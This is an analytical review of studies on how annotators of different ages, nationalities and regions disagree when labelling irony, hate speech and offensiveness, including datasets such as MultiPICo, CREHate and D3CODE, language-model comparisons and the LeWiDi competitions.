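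Casola and colleagues also compared the annotators' votes with labels from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). For each group of annotators, they calculated the correlation between ChatGPT's labels and the group's average vote on each text. They did not prompt ChatGPT to answer as someone of a given age, gender or nationality, as they later did with a different model.

ChatGPT matched annotators under 42 more closely than older ones in seven of the eight languages with results, all except Hindi. In English the correlations were 0.272 for younger annotators and 0.219 for older ones, and in Spanish they were 0.317 and 0.190. Casola and colleagues note that OpenAI had described the labellers for an earlier model, InstructGPT, as quite young, with 75% under 35. These labellers' preferences could have made later models agree more with younger people.

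The larger number of young annotators could produce the same result, because an average of more votes is more reliable and so tends to correlate more strongly with ChatGPT's labels. The Italian panel had only one annotator aged 42 or over, the Hindi panel three and the Dutch panel four.

A rough estimate from Hu and Collier's figures is that differences between texts account for about 20% of the variation in the English votes. At that level, with 48 younger and 25 older annotators and five votes per text, ChatGPT's correlation with the younger group would be about 1.2 times its correlation with the older group even if both groups judged irony in the same way. The actual ratio is 1.24, so the English result gives almost no reason to think that ChatGPT shares young people's sense of irony.

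The five nationalities cast similar numbers of votes in English, so this problem affects them less. ChatGPT's correlation was highest with British annotators, at 0.249, and lowest with Indian annotators, at 0.196. That gap is as large as the gap between age groups in English, though it could easily be due to chance.

Some separate evidence suggests that age matters. *Irony in Emojis* (2025) cites research in which younger people were better at detecting irony in emojis. It also reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, gave emojis lower irony scores when the prompt specified an older person.

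### Nationality compared with other traits

Casola and colleagues divided the annotators of each text by nationality, generation and four other traits, and calculated the average polarisation index for each trait. They then repeated the calculation with random groups of the same sizes. If the real groups score higher than the random ones, the trait is related to how people voted.

The table shows how far the real groups exceeded the random ones in the five languages with more than one recorded nationality.

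| Language | Nationalities | Excess for nationality | Excess for generation | Trait with the largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.1% | 16.9% | Ethnicity, 21.5% |
| Spanish | 5 | 4.0% | 12.3% | Ethnicity, 15.9% |
| German | 3 | 3.7% | 12.1% | Gender, 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 2 | 13.9% | 15.3% | Ethnicity, 23.2% |
| French | 2 | 19.5% | 12.2% | Ethnicity, 44.0% |

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. For generation in English, 16.9% is a rise from about 0.21 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For nationality in French, 19.5% is a rise from about 0.17 to 0.20. Casola and colleagues consider the French figure for ethnicity uncertain because 40 of the 50 annotators were White. After ethnicity, the largest excess in French was 27.3%, for employment status.

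Casola and colleagues conclude that age and student status divide annotators most, because each divided them over 10% more than random grouping did in most of the nine languages. The two overlap, since students are mostly young. Neither showed the largest increase over random grouping in any of the five languages in the table.

These figures are reported without confidence intervals, and with so few annotators, a trait unrelated to irony could score above or below the random groups by chance. For employment status in Italian, the real groups scored 5% lower than the random ones. If chance can produce a gap of that size, it may also explain the 4% excess for nationality in English and Spanish.

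National groups with only one member also push the excess for nationality towards zero in the English and Spanish figures, however much the countries differ. If a text's five votes each come from a different country, every national group is one person, who necessarily agrees with themselves. The index then depends only on how the five votes split, so random groups of one get exactly the same score as the real ones. Votes were not spread perfectly evenly, but many national groups must have been this small.

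The problem is smaller when there are fewer groups. In French and Portuguese, five votes come from only two nationalities, so at least one nationality has three or more votes. Nationality also had the largest excess in these two languages. It may therefore seem important in French and unimportant in English mostly because the number of countries differs.

French therefore gives the strongest evidence that nationality matters. French and Canadian annotators differed more than generations did, or men and women, but less than people with different employment status. In Portuguese, nationality and generation had about the same effect, and ethnicity and student status had larger effects. In German, gender and generation had larger effects than nationality, although the three-way split probably hides some of the difference between countries.

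The figures for English and Spanish cannot show whether nationality matters less than age. Ethnicity had the largest excess in both languages, and it may partly reflect nationality. In English, grouping annotators by ethnicity largely separates Indians from the rest, while grouping them by nationality also separates British, Irish, American and Australian annotators, who may judge irony in much the same way. Comparing Indians with everyone else on all the English texts would be a better test.

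The other four languages allow no comparison between nationalities. The Dutch, Hindi and Italian panels each had annotators of only one nationality. For Arabic, Casola and colleagues could not find enough annotators from the five countries whose texts they had collected, so they accepted any native speaker and left nationality out of the analysis.

More votes per text would help more than another index. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, point out that five annotators split into two groups give at best three votes against two. In two datasets of toxic language with about five votes per comment, they found some comments whose polarisation no grouping of the annotators could explain. They estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to identify the groups behind a disagreement, four times as many as MultiPICo usually has.

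## Hate speech judged in five English-speaking countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected 25 votes per text, compared with about five in MultiPICo. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 social media posts. For each post, five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether it was hate speech, and each country's majority vote became that country's label for the post.

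### The posts and the annotators

Of the 1,580 posts, 980 came from SBIC, an older and mostly American collection of toxic posts. Lee and colleagues gathered the remaining 600, 150 from each of the other four countries, by searching Reddit and the comments under YouTube news videos for groups and insults that local people had listed. For each country, two local people first judged 300 comments. The researchers kept 50 that neither called hateful, 50 that both did, and 50 on which they differed. Because these judges had disagreed on a third of the new posts, agreement on CREHate is probably lower than it would be on ordinary comments.

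Annotators had to be nationals of the country, live there and have spent most of their lives there. This is stricter than the citizenship test in HaHackathon or the residence test in EPIC, and it would exclude most migrants.

CREHate's instructions defined hate speech as an attack on people for inherent characteristics such as race or religion. Annotators were also asked to consider how people of their own nationality would see each post. Each vote is therefore partly a guess about other people's opinions, which could make the countries look more different than they are.

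Annotators who could not judge a post could answer "I don't know", and the researchers still collected five other votes on it. On the South African posts, Australians gave this answer 14.0% of the time and South Africans 4.3%. HaHackathon counted such answers as zeros. Leaving them out is better, although some of the Australians who did vote may have been guessing.

### How much disagreement to expect by chance

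All five country labels agreed on 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country differed from the other four, and on the remaining 18.3% the countries split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of language models that uses part of CREHate, reports that all five countries labelled 365 posts as hate and that they disagreed on another 692. A company moderating these posts would delete 23% of the collection if it removed only those that all five countries labelled as hate, and 67% if it removed those that any of them did.

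But two panels from the same country would also disagree on many posts. If 60% of people in every country consider a post hateful, a panel of five will label it hateful with probability 0.683, so two panels will give it the same label with probability 0.683² + 0.317² = 0.57. They will disagree 43% of the time even though the countries don't differ. If 90% consider it hateful, two panels will agree 98% of the time. The raw figure of 78.8% therefore depends heavily on how many borderline posts the collection contains.

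To find out how much disagreement chance would produce, Lee and colleagues pooled all 25 votes on each post, regardless of country. They drew two groups of five votes at random, took the majority in each, and checked whether the two labels matched. Doing this for all 1,580 posts gave one figure for agreement between random groups. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times.

The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Average agreement between countries was only about two percentage points lower, or 2.58 standard deviations (one passage of the paper gives 2.62). Countries disagreed on 21.2% of posts and random groups on about 19%, so roughly nine tenths of the disagreement between countries would have appeared even if the votes had been grouped at random.

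Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 2.58 standard deviations. In one respect the evidence is stronger still, because the standard deviation is for a single pair of random groups, while the country figure is an average over ten pairs, which should vary less.

In another respect, the test is biased towards finding an effect of nationality, because it shuffles votes individually. A harsh annotator's votes are scattered across the random groups, but in the real data they all count for one country. The 103 Singaporeans cast 7,900 votes, about 77 each, so a few unusually harsh or tolerant people could have shifted Singapore's labels on many posts. A stricter test would keep each person's votes together when shuffling. The individual votes needed to run it are public in *CREHate*, nlee0212's repository on GitHub.

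Agreement also varied between pairs of countries. Australia and Britain agreed more than random groups did, by 3.22 standard deviations, while Singapore and South Africa agreed less than random groups, by 8.44 standard deviations. The six pairs without Singapore averaged 80.5% agreement, almost exactly the same as random groups, and the four pairs with Singapore averaged 76%. Most of the national difference in CREHate is therefore between Singapore and the other four countries. South Africa also differed slightly, agreeing with Australia, Britain and the United States on about 79% of posts, while those three agreed with each other on 82%.

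Some of this disagreement reflects a difference in leniency. Lee and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which in effect checks whether annotators from one country label more posts hateful than annotators from another, and found significant differences for eight of the ten pairs of countries. They did not calculate how much disagreement would remain if every country used the label equally often, so the share due to taste is unknown.

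### Singapore and its recruitment platform

Lee and colleagues recruited annotators from each country through whichever service could supply them. They used Prolific for the Australian, British and South African annotators, Mechanical Turk for the Americans and Tictag for the Singaporeans.

| Country | Platform | Annotators | Aged 20–29 | Alpha within the country | Average agreement with the other four |
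|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Prolific | 216 | 52% | 0.408 | 80% |
| Britain | Prolific | 405 | 28% | 0.425 | 80% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 173 | 73% | 0.351 | 78% |
| United States | Mechanical Turk | 166 | 3% | 0.462 | 80% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 103 | 60% | 0.344 | 76% |

Singapore, the country that differed most, was the only one where annotators were recruited through Tictag. If Tictag's users are younger, more hurried or less used to this kind of work than Prolific's, the effect on their labels will look like an effect of Singaporean culture. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using a single platform in each country may have biased the results. Recruiting a second Singaporean panel through Prolific, or an Australian one through Tictag, would help separate the effects of platform and culture.

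Differences in recruitment platform can't explain all the disagreement between countries. The Australians, Britons and South Africans all came from Prolific, yet South Africans agreed with each of the other two groups on 78% of posts, while Australians and Britons agreed with each other on 84%. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk and still agreed with the Prolific panels 81% of the time, so a change of platform doesn't necessarily lower agreement. But the American panel was unusual, because Lee and colleagues accepted only "Masters", a status Mechanical Turk gives to highly experienced workers, and hardly any of them were in their twenties.

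Other traits varied by country. Every Singaporean annotator was Asian, and 77% of the South Africans were Black. Lee and colleagues found significant differences in labels by country, race, gender and education, but race and country overlapped so much that they can hardly separate the effects of the two. They found no significant differences by age, so the Americans' odd age profile is less of a worry.

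Singapore's labels were also the noisiest, with the lowest agreement among annotators from the same country (alpha 0.344), followed by South Africa's (0.351). Noisier labels match other countries' labels less often, even if opinions are the same everywhere.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose all five countries share the same opinions, each post's chance of a "hate" vote follows a beta distribution centred on 50%, and the alphas in the table give its spread. Australia and Britain should then agree on about 82% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa on about 79%. The actual figures were 84% and 74%. Noise would therefore explain about a third of the gap between the two pairs, and something else, whether culture, platform or leniency, would explain the rest.

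The individual votes cast doubt on the idea of a shared Singaporean view. Cai and Zafarani (2025) found in *Seeing Hate Differently* that two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American did. Even people in closer communities can disagree over what to report. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, though only six to nine people judged each slur.

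### Cultural distance

Lee and colleagues suggest that cultural differences explain the pattern among the countries. They measured the distance between two countries' cultural norms with the Kogut–Singh index. Annotators from countries further apart on the index agreed less about hate speech, with a correlation of −0.658 (p = 0.039).

The p-value treats the ten pairs as independent observations, but they come from only five countries, each of which appears in four pairs. One unusual country can therefore produce a strong correlation by itself. Singapore is such a country, with distances of 2.18 to 3.84 from the other four, while no other pair is more than 0.46 apart.

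The index therefore adds little to the observation that Singapore is different. Coding every pair that includes Singapore as 1 and every other pair as 0 gives a correlation with agreement of about −0.75, which is stronger than the index's own correlation. Only Singapore's panel came from Tictag, so the data support a platform explanation just as well as a cultural one. South Africa also agreed with Singapore least, even though it is the closest country to Singapore on the index.

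A fairer test shuffles the country names in one of the two sets of figures. Of the 120 possible orderings, about 18% give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. With only five countries and one outlier on each measure, the same country will be the outlier on both one time in five by chance. Cultural distance may still matter, but showing it would take many more countries, perhaps as many as the 21 in the next section.

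### Sarcasm, jokes and divisive subjects

To find out why annotators from different countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason, using an existing list of causes of disagreement. At first they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.556), then they settled their differences by discussion.

Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% of the reasons and subjectivity for 37.5%. Sarcasm was the most frequent specific reason, followed by "personal bias", which the researchers assigned to posts on divisive subjects such as politics. Swearing and missing information came next. Wordplay was more common in the SBIC posts than in the newly collected ones.

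In one British example of sarcasm, a commenter asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly. This could be mocking gay people, or it could equally be mocking a previous commenter who had complained about people "playing the gay card". The annotators saw the comment without the surrounding conversation, so they had to guess whom it mocked.

This suggests that judgments of offence in a collection of jokes depend partly on whether the reader has understood the humour. But the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text and didn't ask the annotators. They also didn't examine the 888 posts on which the countries agreed. If sarcasm is just as common in those posts, it doesn't explain the disagreement. People within a country may also disagree about sarcasm as much as people from different countries do.

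Local knowledge can make annotators more or less likely to label a post hateful. One commenter called the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. Only the South African panel labelled this hate speech, perhaps because South Africans associate the party with Black voters. Another post complained that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian, British and South African panels labelled it hateful, but the panel from Singapore, where Malays are a minority, did not. Deferring to the home country would make moderation stricter for the comment about the EFF and more permissive for the post about Malays. It would also leave open whose view in Singapore should count. The published breakdown describes all the Singaporean annotators as Asian, so it does not show how many were Malay.

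The five countries' panels agreed less on the new posts (76.2%) than on those from SBIC (80.5%). Lee and colleagues link this to the posts' local subjects, but they also deliberately included many borderline comments, which would also lower agreement. Agreement was lowest on Australian posts (72.9%) and highest on South African posts (78.5%), even though Australians and Britons were most likely to say they could not judge the South African ones.

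### Which countries the language models matched

Lee and colleagues also asked five language models to classify all the posts, without training them on CREHate. They gave the models the same definition of hate speech they had given the annotators and averaged the results over ten versions of the question. The table shows how often two OpenAI models' answers matched each country's labels, along with results for a newer system, *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

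| Country | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| Britain | 79.7% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Australia | 78.0% | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 69.3% | 83.4% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 71.9% | 81.4% |

A model that gives one answer per post can't match all five countries' labels when they disagree, so its highest possible average agreement is below 100%. If it always gave the majority label, it would match all five countries on 56.2% of posts, four on 25.5% and three on 18.3%, for a maximum average of 87.6%. GPT-4 averaged 78.2%, about as well as one country's panel matched another's.

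GPT-4 matched American labels best and Singaporean labels worst, by a margin of 6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the GPT models are biased towards the labels of Australia, Britain and the United States. But the British, Australian and South African panels show nearly the same pattern, matching American labels on 81% of posts on average and Singaporean labels on 76%. Given how Singapore's labels differ from the others, most of GPT-4's gap would be expected from any outsider, human or machine.

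The evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker still, since its answers matched the Singaporean labels better than the American ones. Among the smaller models, OPT matched the American labels best (69.3%) and the Singaporean labels worst (64.1%). Flan-T5's scores hardly differed between countries, and its lowest was for the United States.

To rule out noisy labels as the cause, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five annotators in a country had agreed. GPT-4 still matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the unanimous posts differed between countries and the Singaporean set may have been harder. GPT-3.5 again matched more of the Singaporean labels (85.1%) than the American ones (82.6%) on unanimous posts.

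Naming a country in the question changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's answers, but it did not improve agreement with that country's labels for any of the five countries. When the question named Singapore, agreement with Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

Tests of newer models leave the question of national bias largely open. Cai and Zafarani had OpenAI's GPT-5 predict individual annotators' votes, and it was right 71.1% of the time. GPT-4's higher score was for predicting majority labels, which is easier than predicting one person's vote, so the difference does not show a decline. Smaller models they trained on CREHate reached about 76%, and their own system reached 77.4%. When they removed its representation of the annotators' backgrounds, accuracy fell to 76.2%, so country and the other recorded traits together added about one percentage point. They do not break down the results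 by country.

Shen and colleagues built CALM on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, and added components meant to represent cultural differences. CALM matched every country's labels better than GPT-4 had. It still matched Singapore's least well, but the gap between the United States and Singapore shrank from 6 points to 3.9. The comparison favours CALM because it was trained on CREHate labels, whereas GPT-4, whose figures come from Lee and colleagues' original study, was not.

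## Offensiveness judged in 21 countries

Lee and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of country from that of the recruitment platform. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring everyone through one platform. In their dataset, 4,309 people living in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments.

The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, with 516 to 554 raters in each. At least three people from every region rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4). Each person rated 40 comments and then answered a questionnaire about moral values. In a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues compare the regions and look for the reasons behind their differences.

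### Comments chosen to divide people

The comments came from two collections published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Earlier annotators had scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. For half of D3CODE, the researchers chose comments with average scores near 0.5, because those had probably split the earlier annotators. Another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% express moral sentiments.

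The rate of disagreement in D3CODE, like the rate for CREHate's borderline posts, can't be generalised to ordinary comments. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, found in 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments that people agreed more at the ends of a hate scale than in the middle.

Choosing comments of middling toxicity also increases the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between raters, because such comments differ less from one another than a random sample would. This should affect a comparison of countries with individuals less, since the shares due to each both grow.

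The raters are also unusual in that all of them reported a high level of English, which in Vietnam or Brazil probably means more education and more contact with foreign media than most people have. Davani and colleagues accept this because they wanted to imitate the way companies hire people around the world to label English text.

They also recruited raters by country of residence, which is a poor guide to culture in some regions. Of the 516 raters in the "Arab Culture" region, 291 lived in the United Arab Emirates or Qatar, where most residents are foreign nationals. Birthplace may be a better guide. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than residence in one dataset, and clearly better than nationality in another.

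### Regional averages

Raters in the Arab Culture region gave the highest average score, 1.19, followed by those in Latin America, at 1.13. The lowest average was 0.80, both in Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and in what Davani and colleagues call the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Regional differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status separately.

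The regional averages hide large differences between countries. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina each averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. If every rater contributed about the same number of ratings, the other three countries in the Sinosphere must together have averaged about 0.9, so the region is tied for the lowest score only because of China.

Davani and colleagues suggest that the Chinese raters may have seemed tolerant because of Chinese norms of language or because the panel was unusual, with two thirds of its members aged 30 to 50. Carelessness is another possibility. The researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check, but the check consisted of five undeniably inoffensive comments, so a person who clicked "not offensive at all" every time would have passed. It could therefore catch careless raters who gave high scores but not those who gave low ones, and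 many of the latter would make a panel look tolerant. Nothing shows that this happened in China, but including a few plainly vile comments in the check would have helped to rule it out.

Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower offensiveness scores, but the trend was not significant across all 21 countries (p = 0.18) and became significant only when China was excluded (p = 0.005).

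Half of the raters saw a definition of extremely offensive language as profanity or rude, hurtful words meant to insult someone. The definition narrowed the regional differences only a little. The F statistic, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. This is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement but a short definition did not.

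The regional pattern also affects how accurate existing tools appear. Davani and colleagues compared each region's majority votes with scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity detector. The correlation was highest for Latin America and Arab Culture and lowest for the Sinosphere and Oceania. Davani and colleagues note that Perspective gives fairly high scores, while raters in the Sinosphere and Oceania give low ones. Low ratings would reduce the correlation if most of a region's votes were at the bottom of the scale, because the votes would then differ little between comments. A constant difference in leniency would not reduce it.

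### "I do not understand"

Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Davani and colleagues found that raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. If this answer measured comprehension, native English speakers should have chosen it less often than people in China or Vietnam, because the comments were in English.

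A lack of local knowledge doesn't explain it well either. In CREHate, Australians were more likely than South Africans to say they could not judge South African posts, as that explanation would predict. In the 21-country study, however, the people with the best chance of knowing the references were among the most likely to say they did not understand the text.

A more plausible explanation is that the groups differ in how willing they are to admit confusion. Raters outside the English-speaking countries had qualified for the work by claiming strong English, so answering "I do not understand" might seem to contradict their application. Some may have feared losing the payment or later work. A native speaker who is puzzled by a comment can attribute the confusion to the way it is written rather than to their own English.

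Fluent readers may also notice more problems. A sarcastic reply shown without the surrounding conversation can seem straightforward to someone who takes it literally but ambiguous to someone who sees that it could be a joke. If this explanation is right, the lower figure partly reflects misunderstandings that the raters did not notice. Some Western raters may instead have used the answer to skip tedious comments. Asking people to paraphrase a sample of the comments would help distinguish these explanations.

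The researchers discarded these answers, which affects the regions unequally. If Ghanaians guess where Canadians decline to answer, the guesses stay in the Ghanaian data and lower its agreement, while some of the hardest cases drop out of the Canadian data. The Ghanaian labels could then look less consistent even if both groups understood equally well.

The discarded answers have a limited effect on regional averages. Suppose Oceania's average of 0.80 covers the 94% of answers that remained. If all the discarded answers had been the maximum of 4, the average would rise to 0.99, and if all had been 0, it would fall to 0.75. Even the higher figure is below the averages for Latin America and Arab Culture, so the discarded answers can't explain those gaps. They could matter for regions with closer averages, and for individual comments, where a region may have only three or four votes.

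### Countries and individuals

Davani and colleagues also found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. These figures cover only leniency, because the model had no country-by-item term to capture a country's particular reaction to a comment.

*Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with more countries. Its 18,125 toxicity ratings came from crowdworkers in 50 countries who scored the same comments. Differences between countries were highly significant, but ratings varied more between individuals.

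Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed D3CODE along with seven other datasets, including CREHate. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as Latin America or Catholic Europe, using a map derived from the World Values Survey. In D3CODE, the zones significantly improved the model's predictions (p < 0.001) but reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5%. Age and gender together reduced it by less than 1%.

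Adding zones to age, gender and other basic traits made a significant difference in six of the eight datasets. In CREHate, it reduced the variation between raters by about another 1%. The largest reduction, 18.5%, was in CulturalFrames, a set of machine-generated images. Raters from each culture judged different images in that dataset, so the images may have caused part of the difference.

A highly significant difference can do little to predict one person's answers, because significance depends on the number of raters as well as the size of the gap. The published figures imply that raters' general harshness has a standard deviation of about 0.83 points. An average over more than 500 raters has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap of 0.39 between Arab Culture and Oceania is very unlikely to be chance.

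The same gap means much less when comparing two individuals. If harshness is roughly normally distributed, a random rater from the Arab Culture region, the harshest, would be harsher than a random rater from Oceania, the least harsh, about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variation, so using them to predict a single rating would reduce the typical error by less than 2%.

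One earlier rating by the same person would be a better predictor. Based on the same figures, two ratings that one person gives to different comments have a correlation of about 0.43, so the first accounts for about 19% of the variation in the second, five times as much as country and region combined. Rosenbusch and Visser found a similar pattern for jokes.

Other background traits can also be statistically significant but predict little. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how harmful people find various prompts, 10 of 13 traits predicted the ratings significantly, but the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation. Allowing for interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%. Most of the variation came from the prompts, which left less for any trait to explain.

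People who share a region and a language can still disagree widely. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria how appropriate chatbot answers were for an Arabic-speaking audience. Two raters differed by one point on average on a five-point scale, even though the instructions referred them to widely recognised community norms. On the most disputed answers, some raters gave a 1 and others a 5, and both sides gave coherent reasons.

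### Moral values as an explanation

D3CODE's questionnaire was meant to help explain differences of both kinds. It has 36 statements and gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on each of six "moral foundations": Care (avoiding harm to others), Equality, Proportionality (rewarding people by merit), Loyalty, Authority and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). Davani and colleagues used the scores to sort the raters into six clusters of people with similar values. Because a cluster can include people from any region, a researcher can check whether a Dutch and a Ghanaian rater with similar values agree more than two Dutch raters with different ones.

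The companion paper used mediation analysis to test whether values explain the regional differences. The analysis checks whether region predicts the offensiveness ratings, whether region predicts the moral scores, and whether the moral scores still predict the ratings once region is in the model. If all three hold, values may explain part of the regional difference. Care and Purity had a significant mediating effect.

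The estimated effects were −0.034 for Care and −0.007 for Purity. A single figure is hard to interpret when there are eight regions, but both effects are small compared with the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regional averages. On this evidence, Care and Purity explain only a little of the regional difference.

Even that part may not reflect morality. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, which would make them appear both more caring and more easily offended. The raters also answered the questionnaire after reading 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which could have influenced their answers about harm.

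Davani and colleagues then split each person's Care score into the country's average and the person's deviation from it. People one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive (p < 0.001). Ratings were 0.27 points higher in countries whose average was one point higher, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.087). Davani and colleagues conclude that individuals' values matter more than their country's.

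The numbers don't support this so clearly. The country effect is larger than the individual effect, and it misses significance partly because there are only 21 countries. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.58, which includes the individual effect. For Purity, both effects were 0.05. The study measured the influence of individual values much more precisely, but that doesn't show that their influence is stronger.

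Davani and colleagues also say that moral values shape ratings far more than region or country does. The 39.5% of variation that lies between individuals doesn't confirm this, because it includes everything that makes one person harsher than another. Care probably accounts for little of it. Even if Care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which would be large on a scale where most people score high, an effect of 0.14 would explain only about 1% of the variation in ratings, while country explains 2.9%.

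Values could still affect ratings in a way these calculations miss. Someone who scores high on Purity may be no harsher overall but react strongly to comments about sex or religion. Comparing agreement within and between the moral clusters is a better way to look for such differences in taste than comparing average scores.

### Comments that offend only some cultures

To find differences over particular comments, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants, by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they put more weight on survival or on self-expression. They called a comment culturally sensitive if a majority of raters in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. Any rating above 0 counted as unsafe.

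In D3CODE, 485 of 4,453 comments (10.9%) met this definition. One was an angry remark about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, while all five in the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did.

Chance alone could account for many of the 485 comments labelled culturally sensitive. If each quadrant had five raters and everyone had the same 25% chance of finding a comment offensive, the method would still label about 10% of such comments culturally sensitive, because the raters who were offended would sometimes fall mostly in the same quadrant. If everyone's chance were 50%, the figure would be about 2%. When Saakyan and colleagues required stronger evidence for each item, the rate across their datasets fell from about 10% to about 3%. Shuffling the raters between quadrants, much as Lee and colleagues shuffled votes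 between countries, would show how many comments to expect by chance.

Differences in leniency probably explain some of the rest. Of the 485 comments, 289 offended raters only in the quadrant with traditional and survival values, which includes Egypt and Nigeria. If raters there find everything somewhat more offensive, they will be the only ones to rate many borderline comments as offensive. Leniency doesn't readily explain the 126 comments that offended raters only in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, because it includes the Western countries, where raters generally gave lower scores. Those that aren't due to chance suggest a real difference in taste.

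### Judging in one's own language

All of D3CODE's raters read texts in English, even if they usually encounter insults in another language. Letting people judge texts from their own country is more natural, but makes countries hard to compare. For *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), three people from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled how YouTube comments from their own country referred to gender. Krippendorff's alpha for the final labels was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. The Nigerian comments may have been more ambiguous, or the three Nigerian annotators may have differed from one another more than most Nigerians do.

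Translating the same text for everyone avoids the first problem. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a translated post that called for punishing "filthy animals". Of these, 72.4% wanted the platform to delete the post or suspend the account. Support for either measure was lower in the United States and higher in France, Brazil and South Africa, but in every country it was more common among people who put preventing harm ahead of free speech. The study used one extreme post, so it can't show whether countries would rank a range of posts differently.

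Americans may stand out more for what they want done about hateful posts than for which posts they find hateful. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans rated a range of messages, with no major differences between the two samples. For example, 87% of Germans and 83% of Americans found "Women should be killed" very or extremely hateful.

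## Training models on individual annotators' labels

Majority voting removes most of the disagreement between annotators before training begins. Researchers can instead train a model on the individual labels, so that it predicts either how annotators will divide on a new text or how a particular annotator will label it. They call the second kind of model perspective-aware.

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) has compared such models since 2021. The first edition included a humour dataset, but Casola and colleagues point out that it came with no information about its annotators. The third, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used the irony corpus MultiPICo, which records each annotator's nationality.

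### Four datasets and two tasks

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic (yes or no) | 18,778 | 506 | about 186 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a response is (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 872 | about 37 |
| Paraphrase Detection | How far two questions mean the same (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 | 500 |
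| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 | about 480 |

In Task A, teams predicted the soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. In Task B, they predicted the answer of each annotator who had labelled the text. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so teams could study each person's earlier answers. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

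### How the scoring works

Suppose five annotators judge a reply, and the first and fourth call it ironic. The soft label is 0.4 for "ironic" and 0.6 for "not ironic". If a system correctly predicts every vote except the fourth, its Task B error rate for this reply is 1/5 = 0.2.

If the system then adds up its five predicted votes, its soft label is 0.2 for "ironic" and 0.8 for "not ironic". The organisers scored soft labels for irony by Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Here the distance is |0.2 − 0.4| + |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.4. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. For the two datasets with numerical scales, the organisers used measures that penalise a prediction more the further it is from the annotators' scores.

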